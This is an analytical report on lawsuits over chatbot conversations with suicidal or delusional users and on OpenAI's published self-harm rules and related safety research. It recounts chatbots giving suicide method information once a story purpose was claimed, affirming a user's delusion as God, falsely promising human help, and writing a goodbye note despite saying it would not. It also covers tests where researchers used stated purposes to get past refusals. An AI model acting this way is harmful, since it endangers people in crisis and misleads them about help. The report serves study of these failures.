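A 13-year-old girl from Colorado confided suicidal thoughts to a Character.AI chatbot 55 times without any crisis intervention, according to AWKO Law. The firm does not name her, but her age and state match those of Juliana Peralta. The number comes from a marketing page, so it calls for caution, and a player might well give a despairing character the same kind of line many times. Even so, the excuse that such a message could have been dialogue gets weaker with each repetition, and asking her one direct question would have interrupted only one scene out of dozens.

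The judge in *Garcia* had allowed most of the claims to proceed, as Bloomberg Government reported, before the parties agreed to settle.

### A role that the user did not think was a game

Something close to role-play can also develop on a general assistant. Michael Lines, 34, survived a suicide attempt that he blames on ChatGPT. His first request to it, in August 2023, was harmless: a cute poem about a pizzeria's Labor Day special. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* in his 2026 suit describes how the conversations changed over the next year and a half. He had a brain injury from an assault in 2013 and a recent diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and by early 2025 he was asking mostly about scripture.

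On 1 March 2025 Lines told GPT-4o that he believed he was the "son of man", and later in the conversation he said he was worried this was just a delusion. GPT-4o told him that he might have a divine calling and that even the greatest religious figures had doubted. When he mentioned that a credit card company had recorded his call, GPT-4o first said that large financial institutions do this routinely. It then suggested that institutions might be reacting to something divine in him, and told him to watch for patterns.

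A co-author might make suggestions like these, working each new detail into the plot, but Lines's lawyers say he did not know he was in a story. They allege that by 28 March the chatbot was speaking to him as God. He wrote that he wanted to "come home", and it told him to come.

Setzer had used the same phrase thirteen months earlier, on another company's product. In both conversations, a chatbot responded in character to a possible metaphor for dying. Setzer was using an app whose characters were openly fictional, whereas Lines was using a tool that people, himself included, consult about recipes and probiotics. A safeguard that searched for words such as "story" or "character" would have found none in his messages.

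*Winters*, another 2026 suit, does not involve self-harm, but one detail is relevant to the purposes users give for their questions. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice kept him resting in a recliner until blood clots in his lungs nearly killed him. He usually phrased his early health questions impersonally. When he asked about a test result in February 2025, ChatGPT asked whether it was his own, according to Tech Justice Law's *Complaint*.

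So GPT-4o could ask whom a question concerned, as it should have in some of the other conversations. But asking did not make it more careful with Winters. It offered him a treatment plan in the same reply, and his lawyers say the chatbot gave him fewer warnings to see a doctor as the conversations grew longer.

*Gray*, the suit over Austin Gordon's death, is harder to classify. 404 Media's *Tell Everyone* reports that Gordon, who was 40, had allegedly become emotionally reliant on ChatGPT. That reliance could have come from ordinary conversation, from things ChatGPT wrote for him, or from both, so the allegation doesn't establish whether the harm came through creative writing.

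### How the cases compare

None of these accounts describes a person who obtained method information by claiming to do research. The only sign of a research framing in any of the cases is OpenAI's statement that Adam Raine sometimes cited academic purposes. *Raine* is also the only case in which the available account shows a user stating a fictional purpose and then getting method information.

The count is small and could change. *Lacey* could add a different kind of harmless pretext, and the coordinated proceeding now includes about four times as many suits against OpenAI as the table below lists.

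| Case | Who supplied the frame | What the person had disclosed before | What the chatbot allegedly did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raine | ChatGPT suggested a writing purpose, and Adam then claimed one | Suicidal thoughts and preparations | Resisted, then gave method information for "a character" | His parents' complaint |
| Lacey | No purpose mentioned | Not stated | Gave method information | Tech Justice Law (summary) |
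| Enneking | No purpose mentioned | Months of talk about suicide | Gave method information and promised human help that never came | Tech Justice Law (summary) |
| Shamblin | No purpose mentioned | Suicidal thoughts | Praised his preparations and announced a handover to a human that did not happen | McGuireWoods |
| Fox | No purpose mentioned | Not stated | Contributed to delusions and suicidal thoughts | Superior Court of California (lawyers' memorandum) |
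| Carrier | No purpose mentioned, though ChatGPT seems to have assumed an innocent one once | Suicidal thoughts from March 2024, later an attempt | Gave up recommending crisis lines when she objected | Tech Justice Law (complaint) |
| Gray | Unclear | Not stated | Fostered emotional reliance | 404 Media |
| Lines (survived) | ChatGPT spoke as God within his delusion | Belief that he was Jesus Christ, and fear that this was a delusion | Affirmed the belief and encouraged him to "come home" | Tech Justice Law (complaint) |
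| Garcia | The product, through a fictional character | Suicidal thoughts, according to his mother | Stayed in character and encouraged him to "come home" | WORLD; Boyle |
| Peralta (apparently) | The product, through a chatbot character | Suicidal thoughts, 55 times | Continued without any crisis intervention | AWKO Law |

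## What did OpenAI's rules say about stated purposes before the lawsuits?

OpenAI's published rules let ChatGPT answer many requests differently depending on the user's stated purpose. But from May 2024, OpenAI also told its models that they "must not encourage or enable self-harm", with no exception for fiction or research. GPT-4o broke that rule in March 2025 when it gave Adam Raine instructions for "a character". The Raines still blame the rules, arguing that OpenAI loosened them twice and left them contradictory. The published rules support some of this, but several of the plaintiffs' claims about them are wrong.

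### The 2022 guidelines

Before the Model Spec, OpenAI gave written guidelines to the people who rated ChatGPT's possible replies during training. It released "a portion" of them with the blog post *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023). The released pages, *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines*, are dated July 2022, though Fortune (2023) reported a later update.

The *First Amended Complaint* reproduces the passage on inappropriate content. The assistant was to refuse requests for such content with a sentence like "I can't answer that". One of the seven categories was self-harm, which covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" acts such as suicide.

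Read literally, this rule barred ordinary fiction, since a suicide scene in a novel depicts suicide. That reading is harder to dismiss because the neighbouring categories had limits that the self-harm category lacked. The violence category covered only content that promotes or glorifies violence or celebrates suffering, which left room for a murder scene, and the adult content category had an exception for sex education. I doubt that reviewers applied the self-harm rule literally, since ChatGPT would then have had to refuse to summarise the plot of *Romeo and Juliet*, but the passage didn't specify which depictions were allowed.

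The plaintiffs read the rule even more broadly, as requiring ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide, including when a user expressed suicidal thoughts. But the passage concerns requests for content, and a person who writes that they want to die has not requested any. OpenAI may have covered such messages in pages it did not release. Without those pages, outsiders also cannot confirm the plaintiffs' claim that the refusal rule stayed in force until May 2024.

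The passage does not mention a user's reasons for asking. Elsewhere in OpenAI's guidelines, though, what ChatGPT could say depended on how the answer was framed. According to Fortune, ChatGPT was not allowed to argue for genocide or terrorist attacks in its own voice, but it could describe the arguments of historical people and movements.

### The Model Spec of May 2024

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) appeared on 8 May, five days before GPT-4o. It separated rules, which users could not override, from defaults, which they could. The ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm was a rule, but it was easy to overlook because OpenAI had put it in a section on information hazards that otherwise covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* does not include self-harm in its list of rules.

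OpenAI illustrated the rule with a user who asks about ways to die by suicide and gives no reason. In the correct reply, the assistant declines to answer and responds to the user's distress. The reply marked as wrong begins with a list of the most common ways, which is close to how GPT-4o answered Adam's first general question on 21 March 2025.

"Assume best intentions" was only a default. OpenAI's examples for it were a question about legal insider trading and a request for content that makes a competitor look bad. OpenAI also accepted in principle that a user's stated purpose can change the model's answer. The model was supposed to refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but tell a shop owner which methods to look out for, even though a thief could use the same reply.

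Fiction comes up mainly in the section on sexual and graphic content, where the model was supposed to stay helpful in safe-for-work creative contexts. None of the self-harm examples involves a story.

In conversations about mental health, OpenAI wanted the model by default to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources. The model was not to "change or quit the conversation". OpenAI also pointed to its rule against enabling self-harm in the same passage.

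The weakest point in this version was an exception that the plaintiffs do not discuss. "Notwithstanding the rules stated above", which included the self-harm rule, the model was never to refuse to transform or analyse text that the user had supplied, as long as the model added no significant new information. Taken literally, this required ChatGPT to polish a suicide note that a user had pasted in. OpenAI probably had translators and content moderators in mind, but it did not limit the exception to them.

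### The revision of February 2025

On 12 February 2025 OpenAI (2025) published a much longer version of its rules, which was current when Adam said he was building a character. It gave each instruction a level of authority. The self-harm rule had the highest level, "platform", which meant that neither users nor developers could override it.

The plaintiffs' main complaint about this version is that OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of "disallowed content" and put it under the heading "Take extra care in risky situations". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025) led with that allegation, which is partly right. The May version had no "disallowed content" list, but its information hazards rule covered self-harm. In February, OpenAI put that rule in the new list and left self-harm out of it.

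The move mattered in one respect. For the "restricted" part of the list, which included information hazards, OpenAI explicitly ruled out exceptions for informational or historical purposes and added that there was no "good cause" exception for research. OpenAI attached no such sentence to the self-harm rule, and did not clearly state there that method information was off limits even when requested for a story or a study.

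The plaintiffs overstate the change in other respects. A *News Alert* (2025) presenting their case claims that OpenAI downgraded the ban to an instruction to "take care" and try to prevent "imminent" harm, so that ChatGPT could help as long as death was not happening at that moment. But the instruction about imminent harm is a separate rule. The self-harm rule still contains the words "must not" and applies whether or not the danger is imminent. The plaintiffs acknowledge the "must not" wording in their complaint, although they call the safeguard ineffective.

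The information hazards rule also still barred "detailed, actionable steps" for activities that could harm people, which on a natural reading includes information about suicide methods.

The revision also closed the gap for user-supplied text. The model could now transform such text only without adding or refining dangerous details, and the exception applied only to restricted and sensitive content. Self-harm was no longer in either group, so the exception could not override the self-harm rule. The plaintiffs describe this move as a weakening, but it made the self-harm rule stricter for user-supplied text, perhaps by accident.

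*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first draft, recommended splitting the information hazards rule in two because the part about catastrophic risks needed to be much harder to work around. This reasoning supports separating self-harm from weapons, but it also gives the plaintiffs an argument, since it implies that the self-harm rule could tolerate more workarounds.

In this version, OpenAI said more openly that the model may sometimes provide information "that it would refuse to provide in a different framing", and it repeated the shoplifting example. It called this "not ideal" but thought it impractical to withhold all knowledge that someone could misuse. If a user did misuse an answer, OpenAI would treat that as "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior", which is similar to the argument it made against Adam nine months later.

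In the shoplifting example, the correct reply to the shop owner lists methods "without detailed instructions for how to carry them out". So even where OpenAI accepted the purpose, it did not want the model to supply a procedure. Under another passage, which fits a novelist's case better, the model should decline to give prohibited help for a permissible goal and suggest other ways to reach that goal.

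Like the February version (OpenAI, 2025), the version dated 11 April 2025, the day Adam died, gave self-harm instructions as an example of harm a model could cause simply by obeying a user.

### Did the rules contradict each other?

According to the complaint, the Model Spec required ChatGPT to refuse requests about suicide, but also to assume best intentions and never ask users what they intended. The plaintiffs call this an impossible task because the model had to refuse suicide requests without being allowed to find out which requests those were.

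Under the February text, the model should "never ask the user to clarify their intent" to decide whether to refuse. But this rule is in the section on illicit behaviour, where the example is a question about the volume of a bomb, and it applies only if nothing else forbids an answer. Another rule forbade giving information about suicide methods, so the model was supposed to refuse whatever the person's reason for asking and didn't need to know it.

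OpenAI also didn't forbid the model from asking questions out of concern. In the mental health section, OpenAI told the model to help users "explore what they are experiencing", which is hard to do without asking questions. A general guideline recommended clarifying questions when a wrong assumption would have serious consequences. In two of OpenAI's example answers on other subjects, the assistant asks, "Why do you ask?"

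The plaintiffs have a better argument about how a model might learn from this text. "Never" is a strong word, and training on one section can affect how a model behaves on subjects that section doesn't cover. A model that learned not to question people's motives when they ask about bombs could well become less likely to question them when they ask about suicide. Whether GPT-4o learned this is unknown, and its behaviour on 21 March suggests otherwise, since it raised the possibility that Adam was asking for personal reasons.

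The ban might even have helped him, because being asked about purpose before the model answers or refuses shows a user which reply will get an answer. GPT-4o's offer of help with writing may have done the same.

The rush to release GPT-4o in May 2024 cannot explain the contradiction, though the plaintiffs say it does. The May version of the rules has no ban on asking about intent, which first appears in the February 2025 version.

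In February, OpenAI raised "Assume best intentions" from a default to a platform-level rule, the same level as the self-harm rule. But OpenAI limited it to ambiguous requests and to matters that the specific restrictions, including the one on self-harm, didn't cover. If two platform-level rules conflicted, the model was to "default to inaction".

The plaintiffs also say that OpenAI programmed ChatGPT to ignore accumulated evidence and assume innocence afresh in each interaction. That is nearly the opposite of the February text, in which OpenAI told the model to consider context, including "user history if available", and to assume that earlier messages were still relevant when that was plausible. In the bomb example, the model should calculate a volume for someone who just asks for it, but refuse the same calculation to someone who has said they want to build the bomb. OpenAI wrote this for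 illicit behaviour, but it shows that the company expected a disclosed intention to override an innocent reading.

A chatbot can follow both the self-harm rule and the instruction never to quit the conversation by declining one question and continuing to talk, as it does in OpenAI's example about a user who wants to starve without others noticing. The self-harm rule also had higher authority. The two are still in tension in practice, because a person who stays in the conversation can ask again in different words, and each attempt is another chance for the safeguard to fail.

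### Would flat refusal have been safer?

The Raines want OpenAI to restore a clear rule against ChatGPT engaging with users about self-harm. Such a rule is easy to test and doesn't depend on judging whether a person is sincere, so users couldn't get around it by claiming to be writing a novel. If ChatGPT had followed such a rule from December 2024, it would not have given Adam any of the method information described in the complaint.

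It would also have replied with something like "I can't answer that" when he first admitted that he found the thought of suicide calming. The published 2022 passage did not require the reply to include a crisis line or sympathy. Someone who has told nobody else could take such a reply as confirmation that the subject can't be talked about. OpenAI seems to have had this risk in mind in 2024, when it marked as wrong a reply in which the assistant says it is uncomfortable and changes the subject.

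Refusing more fictional and research requests would also hurt writers and students. OpenAI had conceded in 2023 that ChatGPT sometimes refused requests it should have answered and sometimes answered requests it should have refused. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) presented the February 2025 revision as a commitment to people's freedom to explore, debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions", with guardrails against real harm. The plaintiffs attribute the same changes to a commercial motive, keeping people in conversation for longer. Both motives could have been present, and the published rules cannot show which mattered more.

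Some clinicians prefer a position between these two. In an open letter of September 2025, which the complaint cites, they recommended that ChatGPT respond to suicidal thoughts by saying that it is not human, that it cannot provide the support the person needs, and that the person should contact someone they trust or call 988. This reply is more caring than the 2022 refusal, but it closely resembles one that OpenAI had marked as a violation, in which the assistant says it is not a therapist and gives a crisis line number. So the dispute is partly about whether a chatbot should offer emotional support to a suicidal person at all, and not all professionals would give OpenAI's answer.

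On paper, both Model Specs roughly required models to always refuse to give method information but allowed flexibility about whether to refuse conversation. The plaintiffs' account tends to merge the two kinds of refusal, which makes the May 2024 change look like permission to discuss methods.

### The same question from two people

Suppose two users each write to ChatGPT, "My narrator dies by suicide in the last chapter. How exactly would he do it?" One is a novelist who has spent the afternoon discussing the plot. The other told ChatGPT an hour earlier that they have a plan to end their own life.

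| Rules | The novelist | The person who disclosed a plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 guidelines, read literally | A refusal, because the answer would depict suicide | The same refusal, with no crisis resources required by the published passage |
| Model Spec, May 2024 | Help with the scene, but no method information | No method information; sympathy, encouragement to seek support, and crisis resources |
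| Model Spec, February 2025 | The same, with an explicit instruction to suggest other ways to reach the goal | The same, with the earlier disclosure taken into account and advice to get immediate help if danger is imminent |

Under both Model Specs, ChatGPT could help the novelist with what the narrator thinks, notices and leaves unsaid, and with how the narrator's sister learns of his death. The second person's disclosure should change the conversation even if the novel is real. ChatGPT could ask directly whether the question is still about the narrator, as long as it still withholds the method if the person says yes.

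The table makes the Model Specs look clearer than they were, because it combines passages from several sections. OpenAI never worked through a case in which an at-risk user gives a creative purpose, so someone rating replies would have had to work out the answer from the rule on self-harm, the advice on mental health and the instruction to assume best intentions. Two careful raters could disagree about how much of the scene to write for the second user, though neither should have approved a list of steps.

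### A written rule is only a target

OpenAI explained in 2023 that it does not explicitly program its models, and compared training them to training a dog. A model generalises from rated examples, so it can learn to apply a rule reliably to blunt questions but not to questions in the middle of a story. The plaintiffs, however, often write that OpenAI "programmed" or "reprogrammed" ChatGPT with each version of the Model Spec.

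When GPT-4o launched, the published rules were an especially uncertain guide to how the model had been trained. Five days earlier, OpenAI had written in the Model Spec that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", although it had based parts of the text on older training documents. In February 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that the models in use did "not yet fully reflect" the new version. Nobody outside the company knows which rules, or which versions of them, had shaped the GPT-4o that Adam was using in March.

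This weakens the plaintiffs' claim that the revisions caused the harm. Their evidence is mostly timing. The *News Alert* puts the share of Adam's chats containing self-harm language at 1.6 percent in January, 11 percent in March and 17 percent in April. But Adam was also becoming more ill over those months and might have written more about suicide under any set of rules. Alice Carrier's case also counts against the claim, because her mother's lawyers accept that ChatGPT responded appropriately to her through 2024, after OpenAI had published its instruction to stay in the conversation.

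The looseness of the rules doesn't excuse OpenAI either. A company that publishes a rule against enabling self-harm has shown it understood the danger, and it is responsible for checking whether its model follows the rule. Outside researchers have started to run such checks. *SpecEval* (2025) tests models against their developers' published documents, using other models as judges.

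## How much does a stated purpose change a chatbot's answer in tests?

Chatbots have repeatedly answered requests they had just refused after testers added a harmless purpose. How often this works is much less certain. The two most quoted figures, a 73.5 percent safety score for GPT-4o and a 53 percent rate of harmful replies, come from tests that did not compare the same request with and without a stated purpose. Most studies that do make this comparison are about other subjects, such as research fraud.

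### Why a purpose can shift the answer

Models learn to be more helpful when a user says a request is for a novel or a class, because most people who say this are telling the truth. The stated purpose is much weaker evidence of the user's intent once the same person has said that they want to die, but models have to learn that exception separately. Conversations in which a user discloses suicidal thoughts and later asks for a story are presumably rarer in training data than short, ordinary requests about stories.

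The order of messages probably matters too. Developers mostly reward a model for answering the latest message well, and a disclosure from an hour ago may be one sentence among thousands. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a research review for Crisis Text Line, a crisis service by text message, concludes that many models ignore what a user said earlier when a later message gives the question a new context.

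A moderation classifier could in principle catch what the model misses, but it is usually designed to detect harmful content rather than a person at risk. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) compared a vendor's moderation endpoint, the kind of classifier that platforms use, with language models instructed to judge suicide risk. Both graded the same real online posts on a four-level scale, and instructions written in clinical terms closed the gap that the endpoint left. This suggests that some of the misses come from what developers ask a classifier to find. The test used single posts, so it doesn't show how either system would handle a user who discloses suicidal thoughts one day and asks for a story a few days later.

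### One prompt or many

The Raines' lawyers rely on test results in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a safety report published in August 2025. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, GPT-4o scored 100 percent on "self-harm/instructions" when testers sent a single harmful prompt, but 73.5 percent in conversations of several exchanges. The lawyers conclude that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with isolated prompts, although people use it in long conversations.

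They describe the score as a success rate for "identifying" this kind of content. OpenAI's later report on GPT-5.4 instead defines the main measure in such tests as the share of outputs that do not break its policy. If the August card used the same measure, GPT-4o produced output that broke the policy in about a quarter of the longer conversations.

OpenAI cautions in an October 2025 update that error rates on these benchmarks are not representative of average use, because it chooses conversations that are hard. The result therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of real conversations about self-harm went wrong. In its notes on GPT-5.1, OpenAI describes the test conversations as close to a "worst case", typically very long, and seeded with bad replies from earlier models. If it built the August conversations in the same way, the conversations behind the two GPT-4o scores differ in difficulty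 as well as length, so length alone can't explain the 26.5-point drop.

The seeding makes the tests more relevant to *Raine* in one respect if Adam's exchanges of 21 and 22 March belonged to one conversation. In that case, ChatGPT was continuing on 22 March from its own bad reply of the day before, which is roughly what these tests simulate.

Neither score isolates the effect of a stated purpose. The complaint does not indicate how many of the test conversations included a story or a research project, or whether GPT-4o scored lower on those. The figures also come from a report that OpenAI published fifteen months after it released GPT-4o. They show how the model performed, but the lawyers have to infer from them which tests OpenAI ran before the release.

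OpenAI has since added tests in which a simulated user continues the conversation. It began using them before it launched GPT-5.3 Instant. A simulated user can react to a refusal, as Adam did, while a fixed script stays the same whatever the model writes.

### Accounts posing as 13-year-olds

The best-known outside test is *Fake Friend* (2025) by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation of online platforms. Its researchers registered three ChatGPT accounts for invented 13-year-olds, one depressed, one fixated on losing weight, and one curious about alcohol and drugs. From each account, they asked GPT-4o 20 prepared questions in a conversation of up to two hours and took up some of the model's own suggestions. When it refused, they said the question was for educational purposes or for a friend. They report that it then gave harmful answers, but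 their key findings include no success rate for this step.

The 53 percent comes from a second test. The researchers sent the same 60 questions 20 times each through OpenAI's API, which developers use to connect their own software to a model, and judged 638 of the 1,200 replies harmful. The questions were apparently sent one at a time, with no account age attached and no earlier refusal. Only one of the 60 included an educational purpose. The 53 percent is therefore mostly a measure of how often GPT-4o gave harmful answers to questions with no stated purpose. It is easy to misread as how often the excuses worked, because the group's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, mentions the two findings one after the other in his introduction.

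The rate also depends on the mix of questions, which ranged from requests for dangerous information to one about foods that relieve stress. Researchers counted an answer as harmful if it could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements. For self-harm alone, Zuromski and colleagues report that 44 percent of replies were harmful.

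A comparison in the report's appendix is more relevant to the lawsuits than the headline number. Through the API, 36 of the 60 questions drew at least one harmful reply in 20 attempts. In the conversations, 45 of the 60 did, although the researchers made far fewer attempts at each question. They suspect that hidden settings in the ChatGPT app made the model more compliant. But the conversations also contained a persona, earlier harmful replies and, after refusals, a claimed purpose, any of which could explain the difference.

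Associated Press reporters reviewed more than three hours of these conversations and found that ChatGPT typically gave a warning followed by detailed, personalised plans, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025). This outside review confirms the group's account of the conversations, but it does not check the labels on the 1,200 API replies.

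Nearly half of the harmful API replies (297 of 638) suggested a way to continue. In one example the group quotes, ChatGPT offered to add a "fictionalized but realistic" suicide note. The chatbot brought up fiction as a way to go further, as it did in Adam Raine's case.

In September 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested GPT-5 using the account of an invented 13-year-old from Dublin called Mimi. The main aim was to find out whether OpenAI would respond to reports of harmful content, and *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* takes its title from the result. The researchers again claimed an educational purpose when GPT-5 did not answer readily. They reported the 20 worst replies and published a few of them, so the test gives no failure rate. In the published excerpts, once GPT-5 had accepted the purpose, it brought it up again unprompted and gave it as the reason it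 could continue.

When asked for a goodbye note from Mimi to her parents, GPT-5 first wrote that it could not generate a realistic note that someone might misuse. It then wrote one and labelled it fictional and educational, which did not make it less usable. Mimi was also the account holder's name, but the excerpts do not show whether the model had access to that name.

In October the group published a direct comparison of the two models, using 120 prompts for each. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that the group judged 63 of GPT-5's replies harmful, against 52 of GPT-4o's. MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025) describes this as "significantly more" harmful responses. If the replies were independent, two equally safe models would differ by at least these 11 replies by chance about one time in six.

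GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue in 99 percent of cases and GPT-4o in 9 percent, a difference far too large to be chance. But the group's earlier test found such encouragement in 47 percent of GPT-4o's harmful replies, so GPT-4o's version or settings may have changed between the two tests.

The group blames GPT-5's results on safe completion, OpenAI's newer approach of helping as far as is safe instead of refusing outright. This is plausible, and Mimi's note looks like an example of that approach failing. But GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways, so comparing the two models cannot show which difference caused the results.

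### Changing one thing at a time

In the study closest to the lawsuits, described by Zuromski and colleagues, the user made clear at the start that they were at high risk and later presented the questions as hypothetical or academic. Most of the models ended up answering. Events happened in the same order in *Raine*, so Adam's exchange about a character was probably not a fluke. But the reviewers mention no matching conversation in which the user simply asked again without a new purpose, and some of the models might have answered then too.

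*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) made cleaner comparisons in a lower-stakes field, using requests for help with research fraud. It tested four features that seemed to affect refusals, including the user's stated goal and motivation. For each feature, a language model rewrote 50 requests to change only that feature. The researchers kept only the rewrites that succeeded, then gave these and the originals to the same eight models.

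Only 13 of the 50 rewrites of the stated goal passed the check, compared with 39 for motivation. Evidently, it is hard to change why someone is asking without also changing what they are asking for. This complicates every claim about framing, including those in the lawsuits. Adam's question about a character may also have differed from his earlier questions in other ways.

Refusals changed most when a request to do something was reworded as a question about whether doing it would be acceptable. Changing the goal or the motivation made less difference. If the same is true of questions about suicide, some of the apparent effect of a stated purpose comes from the form of the accompanying question. Alice Carrier's case fits this, because she got long answers to impersonal factual questions and, as far as her mother's complaint shows, gave no purpose.

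*SciIntBench* (2026), another test about research integrity, used one harmless and four adversarial phrasings of requests. The better the phrasing hid the improper aim, the less often models refused. Self-harm requests probably show the same effect, but its size may differ because developers train models much harder against giving suicide instructions than against helping to manipulate inconvenient data.

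*Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) varied what users revealed about themselves, combining risky and harmless requests about dieting with different signs that the user might have an eating disorder. Of three open models, Gemma changed its behaviour markedly when such signs were present, Qwen complied most often, and Llama fell in between. Some replies opened with a warning or a suggestion to see a specialist but still gave the unsafe diet advice.

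Gemma's result shows that a user's disclosed vulnerability can affect whether a model answers. A developer who says that a chatbot cannot be expected to connect a disclosure with a later request would have to explain why an open model partly does so, at least when both are in its input. The same design would work well for studying stated purposes. Researchers could test prompts with and without a disclosure, each with and without a story, and count the replies in each of the four groups.

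Making models more responsive to disclosures can also make them less helpful. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) gave AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, a short biography of that user. Mentioning a mental health condition tended to make the agents refuse more often, even on harmless tasks, while adversarial wording still raised the level of harm considerably. People who get less help with ordinary tasks after disclosing a diagnosis have a reason to leave it out next time, or to say they are asking for someone else.

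Refusals also affect people who are not at risk. Zuromski and colleagues cite research in which many chatbots refused even to explain what suicide is, and a study that found evidence-based prevention content in only 4 percent of replies to suicide-related questions. A chatbot that refused every question would get a perfect score on a test that counts only harmful answers.

### Newer models and bare questions

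A stated purpose can make a difference only if the chatbot refuses the question when no purpose is given. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often newer models refused in a March 2026 test. The test put 30 questions to GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Scout. Each model was asked each question 100 times through its public website and 100 times through an API, for 30,000 replies in total. Thirteen clinicians had earlier rated how dangerous it would be to answer each question directly.

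| Risk level of the question | Direct answers on the public website | Direct answers through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 4.6% | 24.8% |
| High | 48.4% | 80.1% |
| All 30 questions | 62.2% | 77.4% |

Cantor and colleagues count any reply that gives specific information or guidance as a direct answer, even one that tells a suicidal person to call 988, so the total is a poor measure of danger. The row for very high risk is more useful because it covers the questions that clinicians least wanted a chatbot to answer.

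On the public websites, the five models together rarely answered the most dangerous questions when asked directly, so a stated purpose could make a large difference. They answered questions one level less dangerous about half the time with no purpose given, so a user who mentions a story and gets an answer to one of these may well have got it anyway.

In 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate got harmful answers to more questions in their app conversations than in their API test. Cantor and colleagues, who sent single questions in both settings, found the apps more cautious overall than the APIs, except for Gemini. The companies may have added protections to their apps in the meantime, but the contrast makes it more likely that something about the Center's conversations, such as their length or the claimed purposes, caused the extra harmful answers.

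Differences between models can be larger than any plausible effect of a stated purpose. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) tested five models on messages from people in a mental health crisis. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave harmful replies to 1.92 percent of the self-harm messages, while another model did badly on 28.3 percent. A single figure for "chatbots" hides this difference. All of these models have successors, so even the scores from March 2026 describe chatbots that many people no longer use.

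### Frame, length and agreement

When a chatbot gives way late in a conversation after a user mentions a story, there are at least three possible explanations. The story may have changed how the model interpreted the request. The length of the conversation may have weakened its safeguards. Or it may tend to agree with whatever a user says, and would have accepted any other reply to its refusal. Separating them requires different comparisons:

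| Possible cause | What a test should change | What it should keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Whether the last message gives a purpose | The disclosure, the request and the number of exchanges |
| Length | How many harmless exchanges come before the request | The disclosure, the request and the purpose |
| Agreement | Whether the user answers a refusal with a purpose, an objection or plain insistence | Everything before the refusal |

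The evidence on conversation length is mixed. One study in the review by Zuromski and colleagues found that unsafe content increased as conversations went on. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found an apparently opposite trend, with the odds that the tested model would acknowledge a risk rising by 62 percent roughly every two turns as users disclosed more. At the first message, the model acknowledged risk in 85 percent of cases when the user mentioned past self-injury without suicidal intent, but in only 27 percent when the user mentioned past suicidal thoughts.

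Both findings can be true, because a model can recognise danger without acting on it. GPT-4o called Adam Raine's thoughts "active" suicidal ideation and gave him method information eleven days later. A longer conversation can give a model more evidence that someone is at risk, but also more of its own earlier replies to stay consistent with.

*Lost in Delusion* (2026) describes how that second effect can build up. In one of its long simulated conversations, the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B kept going along with a user's delusion and never intervened, even after the user began to hurt themselves. The paper attributes this to accumulated "narrative debt", meaning the model's earlier replies had built up the story so far that it did not break out of it when the crisis came. The effects of length and frame are hard to separate here because each reply strengthened the frame. The conversation resembles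 Michael Lines's account of ChatGPT speaking to him as God, and neither user had asked for a story.

The tendency to agree has been tested least directly of the three, but there are good reasons to take it seriously. In a 2025 statement quoted by the Raines' lawyers, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". In research summarised by Zuromski and colleagues, chatbots consistently rated warm or validating replies to a suicidal person higher than suicide experts did, including replies that the experts considered clinically inappropriate. For a model with that bias, being supportive may not conflict with accepting a user's explanation, because accepting it is the more agreeable reply.

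If chatbots drop safeguards mainly because they tend to agree with users, removing exceptions for fiction would help little. Users could still get past a safeguard with another reply, as Alice Carrier did when she objected to crisis lines. A test could measure how much the fictional framing contributes by giving the same model one of three replies after the same refusal: Carrier's objection, Adam's claim about a character, or just "please answer".

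## Is a user in crisis who gives a false purpose misusing the product?

OpenAI argues that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT. But in California, misuse defeats a product liability claim only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and ChatGPT had suggested writing as a purpose just before Adam claimed it as his. OpenAI's denial that ChatGPT caused his death may be a stronger defence. Apparently, no court had ruled on either defence in the ChatGPT cases by the start of December 2026.

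### OpenAI's answer and the family's reply

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025, calling Adam's death a tragedy and denying that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company relied partly on Adam's statements to the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it, and that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. OpenAI also cited the more than 100 times that ChatGPT had told him to seek help.

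OpenAI's fallback argument was that if anything "caused" the death, it was at least partly Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", according to a passage quoted in Tangermann's *OpenAI Says Boy's Death Was His Own Fault for Using ChatGPT Wrong*. Lawyers often write such lists because a defendant who omits a defence from its answer may lose the right to raise it later. "Unforeseeable" may therefore be a precaution more than a considered claim that OpenAI never imagined anyone doing this.

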